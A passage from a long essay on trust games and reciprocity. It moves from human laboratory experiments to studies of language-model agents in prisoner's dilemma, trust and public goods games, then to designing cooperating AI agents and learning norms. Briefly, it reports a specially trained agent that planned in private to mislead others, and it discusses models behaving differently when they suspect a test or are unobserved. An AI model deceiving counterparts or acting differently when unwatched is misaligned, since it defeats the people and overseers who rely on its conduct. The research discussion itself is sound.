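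| 11–15 | 52% | 38% | 84% | 39% |
| 16–20 | 53% | 27% | 84% | 51% |

Trust stayed at about 50% in the sorted sessions, while in the random sessions it fell by nearly half. Vernon Smith and Wilson write that cooperation "steadily improved", but for first movers it would be more accurate to say that good partners kept it from declining.

Even a selfish first mover might respond in this way, because passing was more profitable than not passing only in the sorted sessions. Over all 20 rounds, a pass was worth 22.29 in the sorted sessions and 19.49 in the random sessions, compared with a sure 20 for not passing.

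Sharing rose in the sorted sessions, from 51% to 84% of the occasions when a second mover had the choice, but the sorting alone could have produced much of this rise. Of the 32 second movers in these sessions, 17 shared the first time they could. Once the computer sent most of the passes to those 17, the rate would have approached 100% even if everyone had behaved as before.

Rigdon and colleagues also ran a regression that they take to show that trustworthiness developed over time under sorting. It lists 1,240 observations for second movers, one for every pair in every round, but second movers had a choice in only about 565 of them. They may therefore have counted rounds in which the first mover did not pass as failures by the second mover to share. If so, part of the result reflects the behaviour of first movers.

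There is better evidence that bad experiences discouraged cooperators. In the last ten rounds, players who had cooperated at their first opportunity shared the gains 62% of the time in the sorted sessions and 18% in the random ones. About half of all players cooperated at first, so random pairing would have matched these players with another initial cooperator about half the time. Since they shared the gains only 18% of the time, many of them must have stopped cooperating. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four sessions of each kind and players in a session influenced each other.

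The first round is also a check on Vernon Smith's deterrence estimate. Across all eight sessions, 33 of 62 first movers passed in the first round, and 31 of 62 second movers shared at their first opportunity. By his subtraction, doubt deterred nobody. Passing risked only 25 cents, and players expected to use what they learned in later rounds, so it makes sense that fewer people held back.

Players did not know when the game would stop, which may have encouraged cooperation in both kinds of session. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible between selfish players. In these sessions, though, the players were anonymous and changed partners every round, so nobody could build a personal reputation.

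### Small offers, chosen partners and limited punishment

A small first offer limits what Person 1 can lose, but he may not learn much from it. Suppose he starts with a one-tenth version of the $10 game and plans to play the full version once if Person 2 shares. Sharing in the small game costs her $1.50. If that persuades him to pass in the full game, she can take $40 instead of getting $10. An opportunist should therefore share in the small game if this raises the chance that he passes in the full game by more than 5 percentage points.

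Small offers work better when more may follow. Suppose Person 1 passes in every $10 game until Person 2 keeps the money, and then never passes again. Keeping it gains her $15 once but loses her $15 in every later game, because she gets $10 instead of $25. If there is always more than a 50% chance of another game, even a purely selfish Person 2 does better by sharing. Person 1 doesn't need to know her type until one of them can see that the games are about to end or the stakes suddenly rise.

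Person 1 may also be able to choose his partner, but he needs some evidence about her because strangers in a laboratory can't read each other's dispositions. Bracht and Feltovich (2009) compared two kinds of evidence in a trust game. Cooperation rose substantially when first movers could see what the other player had done in the previous round, but letting second movers send a message had little effect. Past sharing is better evidence than a promise because an opportunist can make a promise for free but has to give up money to build a record of sharing.

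A record can be unfair to someone who hasn't had a chance to build one. In Rigdon and colleagues' scoring system, everyone started at zero, and a second mover's score didn't change until somebody passed to her. A trustworthy person whom nobody had trusted therefore ranked alongside people who had kept the money every time. Most second movers got a chance within the first few rounds, but where people choose their own partners, a newcomer could wait much longer.

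Punishment can protect a first mover who has chosen badly, if Person 2 expects him to use it. In one version of the five-game experiment, Person 1 could pay $2 to cut Person 2's payoff from $42 to $4. She gets $30 by sharing, so keeping the money earns her more on average only if the chance of punishment is below 12/38, or about 32%. Three of the seven first movers who could punish did so, and second movers who kept the money averaged $25.71, less than the $30 they would have received by sharing.

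However, the option didn't increase first movers' earnings. Those who passed averaged $12.38, compared with $14 in the baseline, but there were only 16 of them, so the difference could be due to chance. The threat also makes sharing harder to interpret, because an opportunist who fears losing $38 will share for that reason alone.

In a repeated game, Person 1 can punish Person 2 more cheaply by refusing to pass again. He takes his sure $10, and Person 2 misses out on at least the $15 she would have gained from another pass. He doesn't have to be angry to carry out this threat, since passing to someone who has just kept the money is probably a bad bet anyway.

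It is less clear how long Person 1 should keep refusing. In the earlier example, a rule-follower keeps the money one time in ten, so after a single betrayal there is still an 11% chance that Person 2 is worth trusting. If Person 1 never passes again, he will never find out. A tit-for-tat player forgives as soon as the other player cooperates, but Person 2 can't cooperate until Person 1 passes, so Person 1 has to move first. Passing a small amount would put little money at risk.

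## How language-model agents behave in the same games

Developers increasingly use language models, which are AI systems that generate text, as agents that negotiate or buy things for people. Researchers have had them play many of the games that economists designed for people. In one of the latest comparisons, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two generations of models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The older models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The newer ones, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

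In each round, both players got 5 points if they cooperated and 3 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other got 2. The opponents were computer programs, and the experimenters varied three things about them:

- **Reputation:** they told the model that a questionnaire had shown its opponent to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known.
- **Strategy:** a generous program rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating.
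- **Emotion:** after each round the model saw a picture of a face, which might show joy at mutual cooperation, joy at having exploited the model, or nothing.

Each older model played 702 games, and each newer one played 180. The newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous opponents and 18% with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with opponents who had a good reputation (62%) than with those who had a bad one (42%). The older models also responded to both strategy and reputation, though less strongly to strategy.

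This resembles returning kindness, but a selfish player would also cooperate with a generous opponent while rounds remained. To find out whether models have anything like Vernon Smith and Wilson's mechanism, we have to examine each of its steps separately.

### Knowing who gains and who loses

De Melo and colleagues also used the harmony game, which looks like the prisoner's dilemma but gives each player more points for cooperating, whatever the other does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time. In one game, GPT-4o wrote that defecting again was "likely safer" because its opponent had a competitive reputation and both had just defected. That is a reasonable rule in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the harmony game it earned the model fewer points. The newer models cooperated in every round, although each played only one game per combination of reputation, strategy and emotion.

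Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar check on twelve models that anyone can download. The models played a version of the ultimatum game with offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100. A Responder who rejected an offer got 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earned more points than accepting it. Only one model, the only one trained for reasoning, put its threshold where the payoffs required. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three had no threshold.

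These experiments test whether a model can tell what benefits itself. Person 2 in the trust game must also know what benefits Person 1, and whether Person 1 knew that passing would benefit Person 2. Nobody seems to have tested models on this by hiding payoffs, as Gillies and Rigdon did with people. The test would be easy to run, since their three conditions differ only in the instructions. If a model playing Person 2 shared less often when it knew that Person 1 couldn't see its payoffs, it would be responding to what Person 1 knew as well as to what Person 1 did.

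It's also unclear what self-interest means for a player that has no use for money. Researchers sometimes tell the model what to want. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told some models to "Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff." Otherwise, researchers rely on the model to play as though it wanted the points. Two people in a laboratory can be fairly sure that they both like money, but two models would need some other reason to believe that they both want points.

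### Responding to intentions

About half as many people share after a forced pass as after a voluntary one. No published experiment appears to make that comparison with language models. The closest is *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), which gave a model the same record of past exchanges but varied whether a person or a random device had decided how much money to return.

The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on different sets of invented documents about people who use AI. One set described users who mostly wanted to help others, and another described users who mostly wanted to exploit them. The trained models then moved first in a version of the $10 investment game adapted from Xie and co-authors. Xie's 2024 experiments had found that models given human personas generally sent money to strangers. When a device decided how much money was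 returned, the other player still kept the rest.

| Past returns over ten exchanges | Documents described users as | Sent when a person decided | Sent when a device decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | Helpful | about $8.60 | $8.90 |
| Generous | Exploitative | $7.30 | $9.00 |
| Very low | Helpful | $4.30 | $5.40 |
| Very low | Exploitative | $0.08 | $7.19 |

In the last row, the device had returned as little as the person, so a model maximizing only its own earnings should have sent little to either. Instead, the model withheld money from someone who had chosen to return little, but not from someone who had benefited when a device returned little. This resembles Adam Smith's view that resentment requires an intended hurt. But the model might also have sent money after the device's low return because later results could improve by chance.

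The evidence for a general response to intentions is weak. The Qwen version trained on helpful users sent only about a dollar more when a device decided than when a person did. In a second model, OLMo, the version trained on exploitative users sent $3.50 with a device and $1.50 with a person, a much smaller gap than the same version of Qwen showed. Qwen also responded oddly to evidence of exploitation. After three exploitative exchanges, both versions sent a person nothing, but after ten, the version trained on helpful users sent $4.30.

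Training data about people can also affect whether a model attributes bad intentions to them. The version trained on data about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions. In Vernon Smith and Wilson's formula, players bring a social history to the game, and a language model's training data may have a similar effect.

De Melo and colleagues' experiment provides another kind of evidence, because the opponent's face suggested how the opponent felt about a result without changing the points. The older models cooperated 55% of the time with opponents who showed cooperative emotions and 44% of the time with those who showed competitive ones. The newer models showed no overall difference, though Gemini 3 still responded to the faces. Reading intentions from a face also differs from inferring them from the alternative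 that someone gave up.

A proper test would have the model face Person 2's choice from the forced-trust experiment. In one version Person 1 would have chosen to pass, in another the rules would have required it, and in a third a coin flip would have decided. The experimenter would need to vary the wording and the order of the options, since a model might react to the word "required" rather than to what it implies about Person 1.

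*General Social Agents* (2025) reprints a set of games by Charness and Rabin that provides human results for comparison. In these games, player B chooses between 400 points for each player and 750 for player A with 400 for B, so B gets 400 either way. When A had passed up 750 points for himself and none for B to offer this choice, 94% of Bs chose to help A. When A had instead passed up 550 points each, which would have been better for B, only 67% did. A model that responds to intentions should show a similar difference.

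### Keeping a rule when breaking it pays

The last round of a repeated game helps show whether an agent follows a rule, because neither player can later punish or reward what the other does there. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) examined last-round play in an experiment with 25 models and 38 games. The models played each other, copies of themselves and programs with fixed strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of prisoner's dilemma rounds and GPT-5 Nano in 1.5%.

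| Model | Experiment | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | de Melo and colleagues | Always cooperated with generous opponents |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Affonso | Cooperated 57% of the time |
| GPT-5.2 | de Melo and colleagues | Always defected, even against generous opponents |
| Gemini 3 | de Melo and colleagues | Always cooperated with generous opponents of good reputation; otherwise varied |
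| Gemini 3 Pro | Affonso | Never cooperated, after cooperating over half the time until round nine |

People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games, according to Affonso. Claude's behaviour fits a rule against exploiting someone who has cooperated. The 57% figure seems to be an average over all kinds of opponents, including programs that always defect, so Claude may have cooperated with nearly all the cooperative ones. Affonso notes that the Claude models may not apply backward induction, which is possible, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no trouble working out the harmony game.

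GPT-5.2 looks more like the selfish player in Kreps and colleagues' model, who cooperates only to protect his reputation.

The two experiments produced different results for Gemini 3. De Melo and colleagues used a longer game, a cover story and opponents with stated reputations, and any of these could explain the difference. If Gemini follows a rule about the last round, that rule depends on details that a counterpart may not know.

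There is much less evidence on whether models keep rules when nobody is watching. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) includes five public goods games with visible contributions and five with hidden ones, too few for a firm conclusion. The experimenter can also still see contributions that are hidden from other players. When Cox and Deck ran a trust game in which the experimenter could not observe individual choices, most second movers kept the money.

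Kumar and colleagues looked at what models planned in private. They put one agent trained on exploitative users into a group of five that shared a limited resource. In all 15 runs, that agent planned in the first month to mislead the others, and every group used up the resource within a year. With an agent trained on helpful users instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted. The experiment shows that an agent can present itself differently in public and in private, but it can't show how often an ordinary model would, since the experimenters had trained this one on descriptions of exploitation.

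A better experiment would have a model divide a budget between its own project and another agent's during an ordinary office task. In one version, the other agent would receive a record of the division. In the other, the software would delete the record and report only that the task was finished. A model with an internalised rule should divide the money the same way in both versions.

### Does reasoning replace rules with calculation?

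Two widely discussed studies from 2025 suggested that reasoning makes models selfish. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models with and without reasoning play each game 100 times. The figures are cooperation rates.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
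| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

They also put GPT-4o and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, into groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually reduced its own contributions.

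Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one without those options. The four non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 and gave 5 or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Agents whose cooperation collapsed mentioned game-theoretic equilibrium and free-riding more often in their stated reasons.

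Most of these comparisons are between models with different training, so the apparent move from following a rule to calculating each act may come from the training instead. Cooperation changes much less when the same model plays with its reasoning turned on and off. Claude's cooperation fell by only 4 and 6 percentage points in two comparisons in Li and Shirado's experiment (exact tests, p ≈ 0.12 and 0.06). In Affonso's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that average contributions by OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as the reasoning setting went from low to high, though they ran the highest setting only once.

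Li and Shirado did find a large effect within a single model. GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly and in 33% when it worked through 15 steps. But GPT-4o had written those steps beforehand, and in their example the last step includes ensuring self-interest. The steps may therefore have given the model a goal as well as more opportunity to think.

Results from later models also weaken the general claim. De Melo and colleagues found that the three reasoning models they tested cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time, at least as often as most of the older ones. They acknowledge that the two generations differ in training and size as well as in reasoning. Affonso found that which company developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's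 small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) describes a similar "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models. We may therefore learn little about a model's conduct from its predecessor's.

Reasoning seems to help models work out who gains and who loses, as the harmony game shows, but models can still differ in how they act on that knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 could both work out that defecting in the last round had a higher payoff, but only GPT-5.2 defected. Vernon Smith relies on this distinction between preferring more and taking more.

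An agent that doesn't calculate isn't necessarily following a good rule. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 rarely forgave a single defection and ignored changes in the chance of another round, though that chance strongly affects whether people cooperate. GPT-4 may have been following a fixed rule in that game, but the rule wasn't especially useful.

### People, other models and copies

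Long and Teplica tested whether models behave differently when told they are playing themselves. Pairs of models played 20 rounds of a public goods game, with each model contributing up to 10 points a round. The experimenters told each model that its opponent was either "another AI agent" or the same model as itself. They had paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, so the second description was false.

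The name changed average contributions by up to about 4 points, but not always in the same direction. When both players were instructed to be selfish, all four models gave more to a supposed copy. That would make sense if a player expected its copy to make the same choice. When both were instructed to consider the common good, all four models gave less to a supposed copy, which is harder to explain.

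The pattern changed when Long and Teplica rephrased the instructions, stopped asking for reasons and stopped reminding models who their opponent was. GPT-4o and Claude then gave slightly less to a supposed copy in most versions, and the extra generosity of selfish players nearly disappeared. In a third experiment, four real copies of Claude played together, and those told to consider the common good gave as much as 2.5 points more when they knew they were copies. A name clearly can affect cooperation, but these results don't let us predict whether it will increase or decrease it.

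Long and Teplica didn't include a human opponent. Kumar and colleagues compared people with AI agents, and the amounts their two versions of Qwen sent differed less when the recipient was an unfamiliar AI agent than when it was an unfamiliar person. After ten generous exchanges, the version trained on exploitative users sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but $3.70 to a regular user of AI assistants.

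A lower expected return does not explain this distinction. When asked what a user with that record would return on the full $10, the two versions gave almost the same answer, about $15, but the distrustful version still sent less than half as much as the other. An agent's forecast of a counterpart's behavior may therefore be a poor guide to how the agent will treat that counterpart.

### Unfamiliar partners and enforcing rules

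Most of these experiments use games with two or three clearly labelled options. The 2024 Concordia contest tested agents in longer scenarios written in ordinary language, such as haggling, choosing a pub and organising workers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Chandler Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. Entrants designed the memory and other software around a language model and had to submit their agents without knowing the final scenarios or partners.

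In "resident" scenarios, most participants were copies of the entrant's agent, with a few outsiders. This tested whether the copies would keep cooperating when some participants behaved differently. In "visitor" scenarios, a single copy joined an established group and had to work out its customs. Its position was similar to that of someone who knows what others want but not which rules they follow.

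Some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. The score measured how far agents reached cooperative outcomes, not their reasons, so an agent that calculated its advantage and one that followed a rule could have scored equally well. The organisers also chose scenarios where an agent benefited only by finding mutual gains, which leaves out cases where keeping a rule only leaves the agent worse off.

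In the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues copied, people punished others 1.66 times as often as they rewarded them. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished anyone. Adam Smith thought that gratitude and resentment both support rules of conduct, but these models seem to have acted mainly on something like gratitude. The models without reasoning still cooperated well, perhaps because they rarely met anyone who tried to exploit them.

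### Games the models have read about

Language models' training data probably contains thousands of pages about the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, including what people usually do in them. A model that shares may be reproducing those results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises this possibility for the ultimatum game. Most models in that study rejected unfair offers more often after prompts that induced sadness or disgust, as people do, but the effect may be well represented in their training data.

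Bin Tareaf's study is the most thorough attempt to deal with this problem. He asked models whether they recognised each game, changed the payoffs so that the familiar result was no longer profitable, and compared the models with people over time. First-round contributions to a public good were close to the human average for eight of eleven models, but none matched how people behaved by the end. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) similarly found that older models playing trust games differed more from people when the game was repeated. A model could easily learn a typical first move from a textbook without learning how people respond to each other.

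Small changes to the instructions can also affect behaviour. One model that Bin Tareaf tested cooperated 58 percentage points less when he swapped the order of the two options. But presenting the same information in a different way affected behaviour in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by giving the agent a selfish personality, affected it in 56 of 111. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) warns that answers in dictator games can depend on specific wording or even punctuation.

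A hundred trials of one model with one prompt give a precise estimate of how the model responds to that prompt, but little idea of how it would respond to another. Researchers would usually learn more from running ten trials with each of ten wordings.

None of these experiments shows how much models change their behaviour because they suspect a test. Models do sometimes seem to notice the experimenter. In Long and Teplica's first experiment, Claude occasionally remarked that "the human" had repeated the rules, and once complained that this was the seventh reminder. Such remarks were rare, but a model could act on a suspicion without mentioning it.

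*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) recommends moving beyond games designed for human laboratories to more substantial economic cooperation between AI agents. The trust game could be hidden in such a task. For example, one agent could release data early so that a second could finish a profitable job, and the second could then share the fee or keep it. The experimenter would also present the same decision as a labelled trust game and compare the results. If the model shared only in the labelled version, it would probably be following what it had learned about the game rather than a rule about returning kindness.

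Even if it shared in both, it might not do so for the same reasons as people. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that similar behaviour in people and AI systems needn't come from the same process. To look for the missing approval directly, researchers could use a method from *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro act as onlookers and approve or disapprove of a player's act, 50 times for each situation. They could collect these judgements first and then test whether the same model, when playing for its own points, does what it approved of in others.

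## Building AI agents that cooperate by rule

An AI agent has no use for money of its own, and its developer could tell it to maximise profit, please customers or lose on purpose. Two such agents need to know whose gains and losses to count before they can judge who gains and who loses from an action.

### Whose self-interest has to be known

Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to buy supplies and tells it to get the lowest price per item. One week, an early delivery would save the hotel from cancelling a wedding dinner but would not improve the agent's score. A seller that looked only at the agent's objective would conclude that early delivery helped nobody.

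The hotel's interests are a better guide to who is helped, since the result affects the hotel. They are also easier to know, because almost everyone assumes that firms prefer more money to less, and firms know that others assume this. Non-satiation therefore carries over quite well to AI agents if it describes their principals, the people or firms they act for. An agent's own objective still helps predict what it will do, so the agent's type includes both its objective and its rules.

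A counterpart also has to know whom the agent represents. Han and colleagues note that artificial agents may coordinate because one company owns them, so two apparently separate bidders could be working for the same firm. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) raise the problem of an AI system whose owner nobody can identify. They suggest some systems might have to register as legal persons so that there is someone to sanction.

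Firms could deal with much of this by publishing a mandate for each agent, stating the agent's goals and what it may spend or concede. A digital signature could link the agent to its firm. The two agents could then use a shared protocol to confirm what each has received, so that each knows what the other knows. The mechanism uses only the first few levels of common knowledge, so a short exchange of confirmations might be enough.

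The agents must also mean the same thing by their messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents with different interfaces may connect the same words to different actions. "Early" could mean Tuesday in one firm's software and before noon in another's.

The case for these arrangements is inferred from experiments with people, who share more when both players know the payoffs. Those experiments don't show that a signed mandate would have the same effect on software.

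### Why agents discount what they are told

If everyone knows that firms want more money, everyone also knows that a firm may lie to get it. Suppose a bakery has a wholesaler's Tuesday delivery slot and a hotel has the Thursday slot. Swapping would cost the bakery $200. The swap is worth either $2,000 or $300 to the hotel, with equal probability, and only the hotel's agent knows which.

If the bakery's agent charged whatever the hotel's agent said the swap was worth, the hotel's agent would always say $300. The bakery's agent should therefore ignore the report and set its own price. It would always sell at just under $300 and make about $100, while at just under $2,000 it would sell half the time but make about $900 on average, so it asks for the higher price. When the swap is worth only $300 to the hotel, the firms make no deal, though both could have gained from one.

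*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes this trade-off, in which asking for more raises the risk of a refusal. It cites Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who showed in 1983 that a buyer and seller who don't know each other's valuations can't be sure of trading whenever both would gain. Making the agents more capable won't necessarily solve this problem, because it comes from their incentives.

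When the bakery gives slots away as favours, the hotel's agent has the opposite incentive and will exaggerate its need. It might ask for a swap that is worth only $50 to the hotel but costs the bakery $200.

Evidence limits this kind of lying. A hotel can show a wedding booking, for example. Verified identity also helps if other firms will hear about a false claim. Another remedy is to make asking costly. If the hotel's agent has to commit to a return favour costing $150, it will ask only when early delivery is worth more than that.

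Vernon Smith's mechanism also needs less information than a bargain over price. The bakery's agent has to know that the hotel would be better off with a Tuesday delivery, but it doesn't need the hotel to say truthfully how much better off. A hotel with a wedding on Wednesday has little reason to lie about preferring Tuesday.

### The bakery and the hotel

Now suppose the swap is worth $2,000 to the hotel, and the two agents will deal with each other only once. After the swap, the hotel's van could carry a load for the bakery, which would cost the hotel $150 and save the bakery $500. No contract requires the hotel to do this.

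| What happens | Bakery | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery keeps its slot | $0 | $0 |
| They swap and the hotel carries the load | +$300 | +$1,850 |
| They swap and the hotel does nothing | −$200 | +$2,000 |

This is a trust game. An agent that cares only about its firm's earnings will leave the load behind, so the bakery's agent, reasoning by backward induction, keeps its slot. Swapping raises the bakery's expected earnings if the chance of a return favour is above 40%.

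The rule-following solution goes through these steps:

1. The bakery's agent sees the hotel's request and the booking, and knows that firms prefer more money. It can tell that a swap would help the hotel and cost the bakery something.
2. It grants the request in a message that refers to the wedding and states the $200 cost. The hotel's agent then knows that the bakery's agent knew whom it was helping.
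3. The hotel's agent checks whether the bakery's agent could have refused. If the wholesaler's software had reassigned the slots automatically, the hotel would have gained the same $2,000 but would owe the bakery no gratitude.
4. The hotel's agent follows a rule of returning voluntary favours when it can do so cheaply, and sends the van.

The third step is harder with software than with people. The bakery's agent may grant every request that is easy to grant because its developer set it up that way, and it is unclear whether this counts as intending to help. One reasonable answer is that the intention lies in the bakery's decision to give the agent that instruction. A swap caused by a software fault would then earn nothing, even though the agent could have refused.

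In the fourth step, the hotel's agent would need the hotel's permission because it would be spending $150 of the hotel's money, whereas Person 2 in the trust game gives up her own. The hotel has a good reason to give it if the bakery's agent can see that permission beforehand, since the hotel then gets $1,850 instead of nothing. This is Gauthier's argument, except that the bakery's agent relies on a published mandate instead of an honest face. An auditor could check the mandate, but would also have to test the agent, because small changes in wording can alter what a language model does.

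The two firms could avoid the problem by signing a contract. That would make sense for large sums, but a contract may cost more than a small favour is worth. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also describes the law on AI agents' contractual obligations as underdeveloped.

No one appears to have run this whole example with AI agents. The evidence for its steps comes mostly from people:

| Step | Found in people | Found in AI agents |
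|---|---|---|
| Seeing who gains | Less sharing when experimenters hid the other player's payoffs | Newer models can work out what benefits themselves |
| Knowing that the helper knew | More sharing when the first mover also knew the payoffs | Apparently untested |
| Checking that the help was voluntary | Less sharing after a forced pass | One specially trained model withheld money from a stingy person but not after a stingy random device |
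| Returning the favour at a cost | Most shared, but fewer when the experimenter couldn't trace them | Some models cooperate in the last round and others defect |

### Learning rules from what others give up

The hotel could write the rule about returning favours into its agent's instructions. But no firm can write down every custom its agent will meet, so the agent may have to learn some of them.

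Knowing what others want can help an agent learn the rules they follow. If someone who likes apples keeps walking past a full tree, there is probably a rule against picking them. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that learn rules from such "apparent violations of self-interest". The agents earn rewards by eating apples in a simulated orchard. The apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many or let the river get dirty.

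The learner starts with a list of 68 possible rules and gives each a low probability. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory. Others are obligations, which have a trigger, a goal and a deadline, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps when it is more than 30% dirty. The learner then repeats the same procedure at every step:

1. For each possible rule, it works out how good each action would be for an agent that wanted apples and followed that rule.
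2. It assumes that others usually choose actions that are good for them, which tells it how likely their actual choices would be under the rule.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of rules that make those choices likely and lower the probability of the rest.
4. It obeys any rule whose probability passes a threshold.

For example, suppose an agent would walk past an apple 90% of the time if a rule forbade taking it and 10% of the time otherwise. A learner that starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the rule exists would raise this to 32% after seeing one agent walk past, 81% after two and 97% after three.

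The learner obeys because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan reduce its reward whenever it breaks a rule it believes in. Nobody punishes it, so in this sense the rule is internalised from the start. A developer can build in this motive, which people acquire only through a long upbringing.

In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas trial-and-error methods need millions. By the end it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it had adopted were real. Some of its mistakes came from treating things the agents didn't usually do as forbidden. For instance, the river was rarely very dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move at those times and concluded that moving was forbidden then.

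Obligations were harder to learn. One rule required a farmer to pay the agent who cleaned the river, but the farmer had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this rule only a 40% chance of being real. In another experiment, new agents replaced old ones over several generations. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps.

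This is a problem for the hotel and the bakery, because "return a favour" is an obligation. It applies only after someone has done a favour, so a newcomer seldom sees anyone follow it. A prohibition on exploiting agents that have taken a risk for you might be easier to pass on.

The learner also has to be right about what others want. If the agent in the orchard didn't like apples, a learner who thought it did would mistake its indifference for obedience. An AI agent that misjudged a firm's interests could likewise infer rules that don't exist.

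Three learners that started with no rules also came to agree on some, though many of these served no purpose. In the hospital simulation in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024), agents largely avoided pointless rules and believed most strongly in the core clinical protocols, but they had some help from outside regulation.

### Learning rules from approval

Leibo and colleagues give approval a larger role. In their theory, behaviour is normative when a community conventionally encourages it or discourages the alternative. People can put explicit norms, such as laws, into words, but they recognise breaches of implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, without being able to state those norms precisely. A developer can give a language model explicit norms in its instructions, while implicit ones usually require further training. Leibo and colleagues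 propose that AI systems keep learning from how people react to them and from watching people correct each other.

This resembles Adam Smith's account of learning from other people's faces, but Leibo and colleagues describe people as choosing by completing familiar patterns rather than by maximising utility. On that view, an agent could learn to return favours without working out who gains.

Approval alone may not be enough to make an agent cooperate in a single private encounter. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes social norms, which come with an expectation of sanctions, from moral rules, which people follow out of conviction whatever others do. If nobody will find out how the hotel's agent treated the bakery, the agent needs something closer to a moral rule.

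Recent tests suggest that language models aren't yet good at learning unfamiliar norms. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, where six to ten agents follow an arbitrary hidden rule, such as queuing in a zigzag or using a particular door. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, then must complete new tasks without breaking it.

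Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the experimenters told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its difficulty was discovering the rule. Human players reached 88%, but this figure uses only the best result for each rule and so overstates human performance.

The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others break the rule, and almost nothing from seeing others obey it. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It watched others make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped the belief only after receiving a penalty itself. Adam Smith, by contrast, thought people formed their rules mostly by watching others. An agent that has to offend people before it learns their rules is badly suited to meeting them only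 once.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) used conversation instead of movement. A newcomer could get help with difficult questions only if it followed the group's hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise the others replied "No response." Models with only a memory of earlier conversations largely failed. Adding a separate component to look for norms helped, but the models then copied the group's harmless habits as well as its rule, even when the experimenters penalised them for it.

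When Li and colleagues gave the other agents a meaningless habit, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't confuse it with a rule in this way. But they tested this only on eight rules the model had already mastered, and a red cross is a clearer signal than silence.

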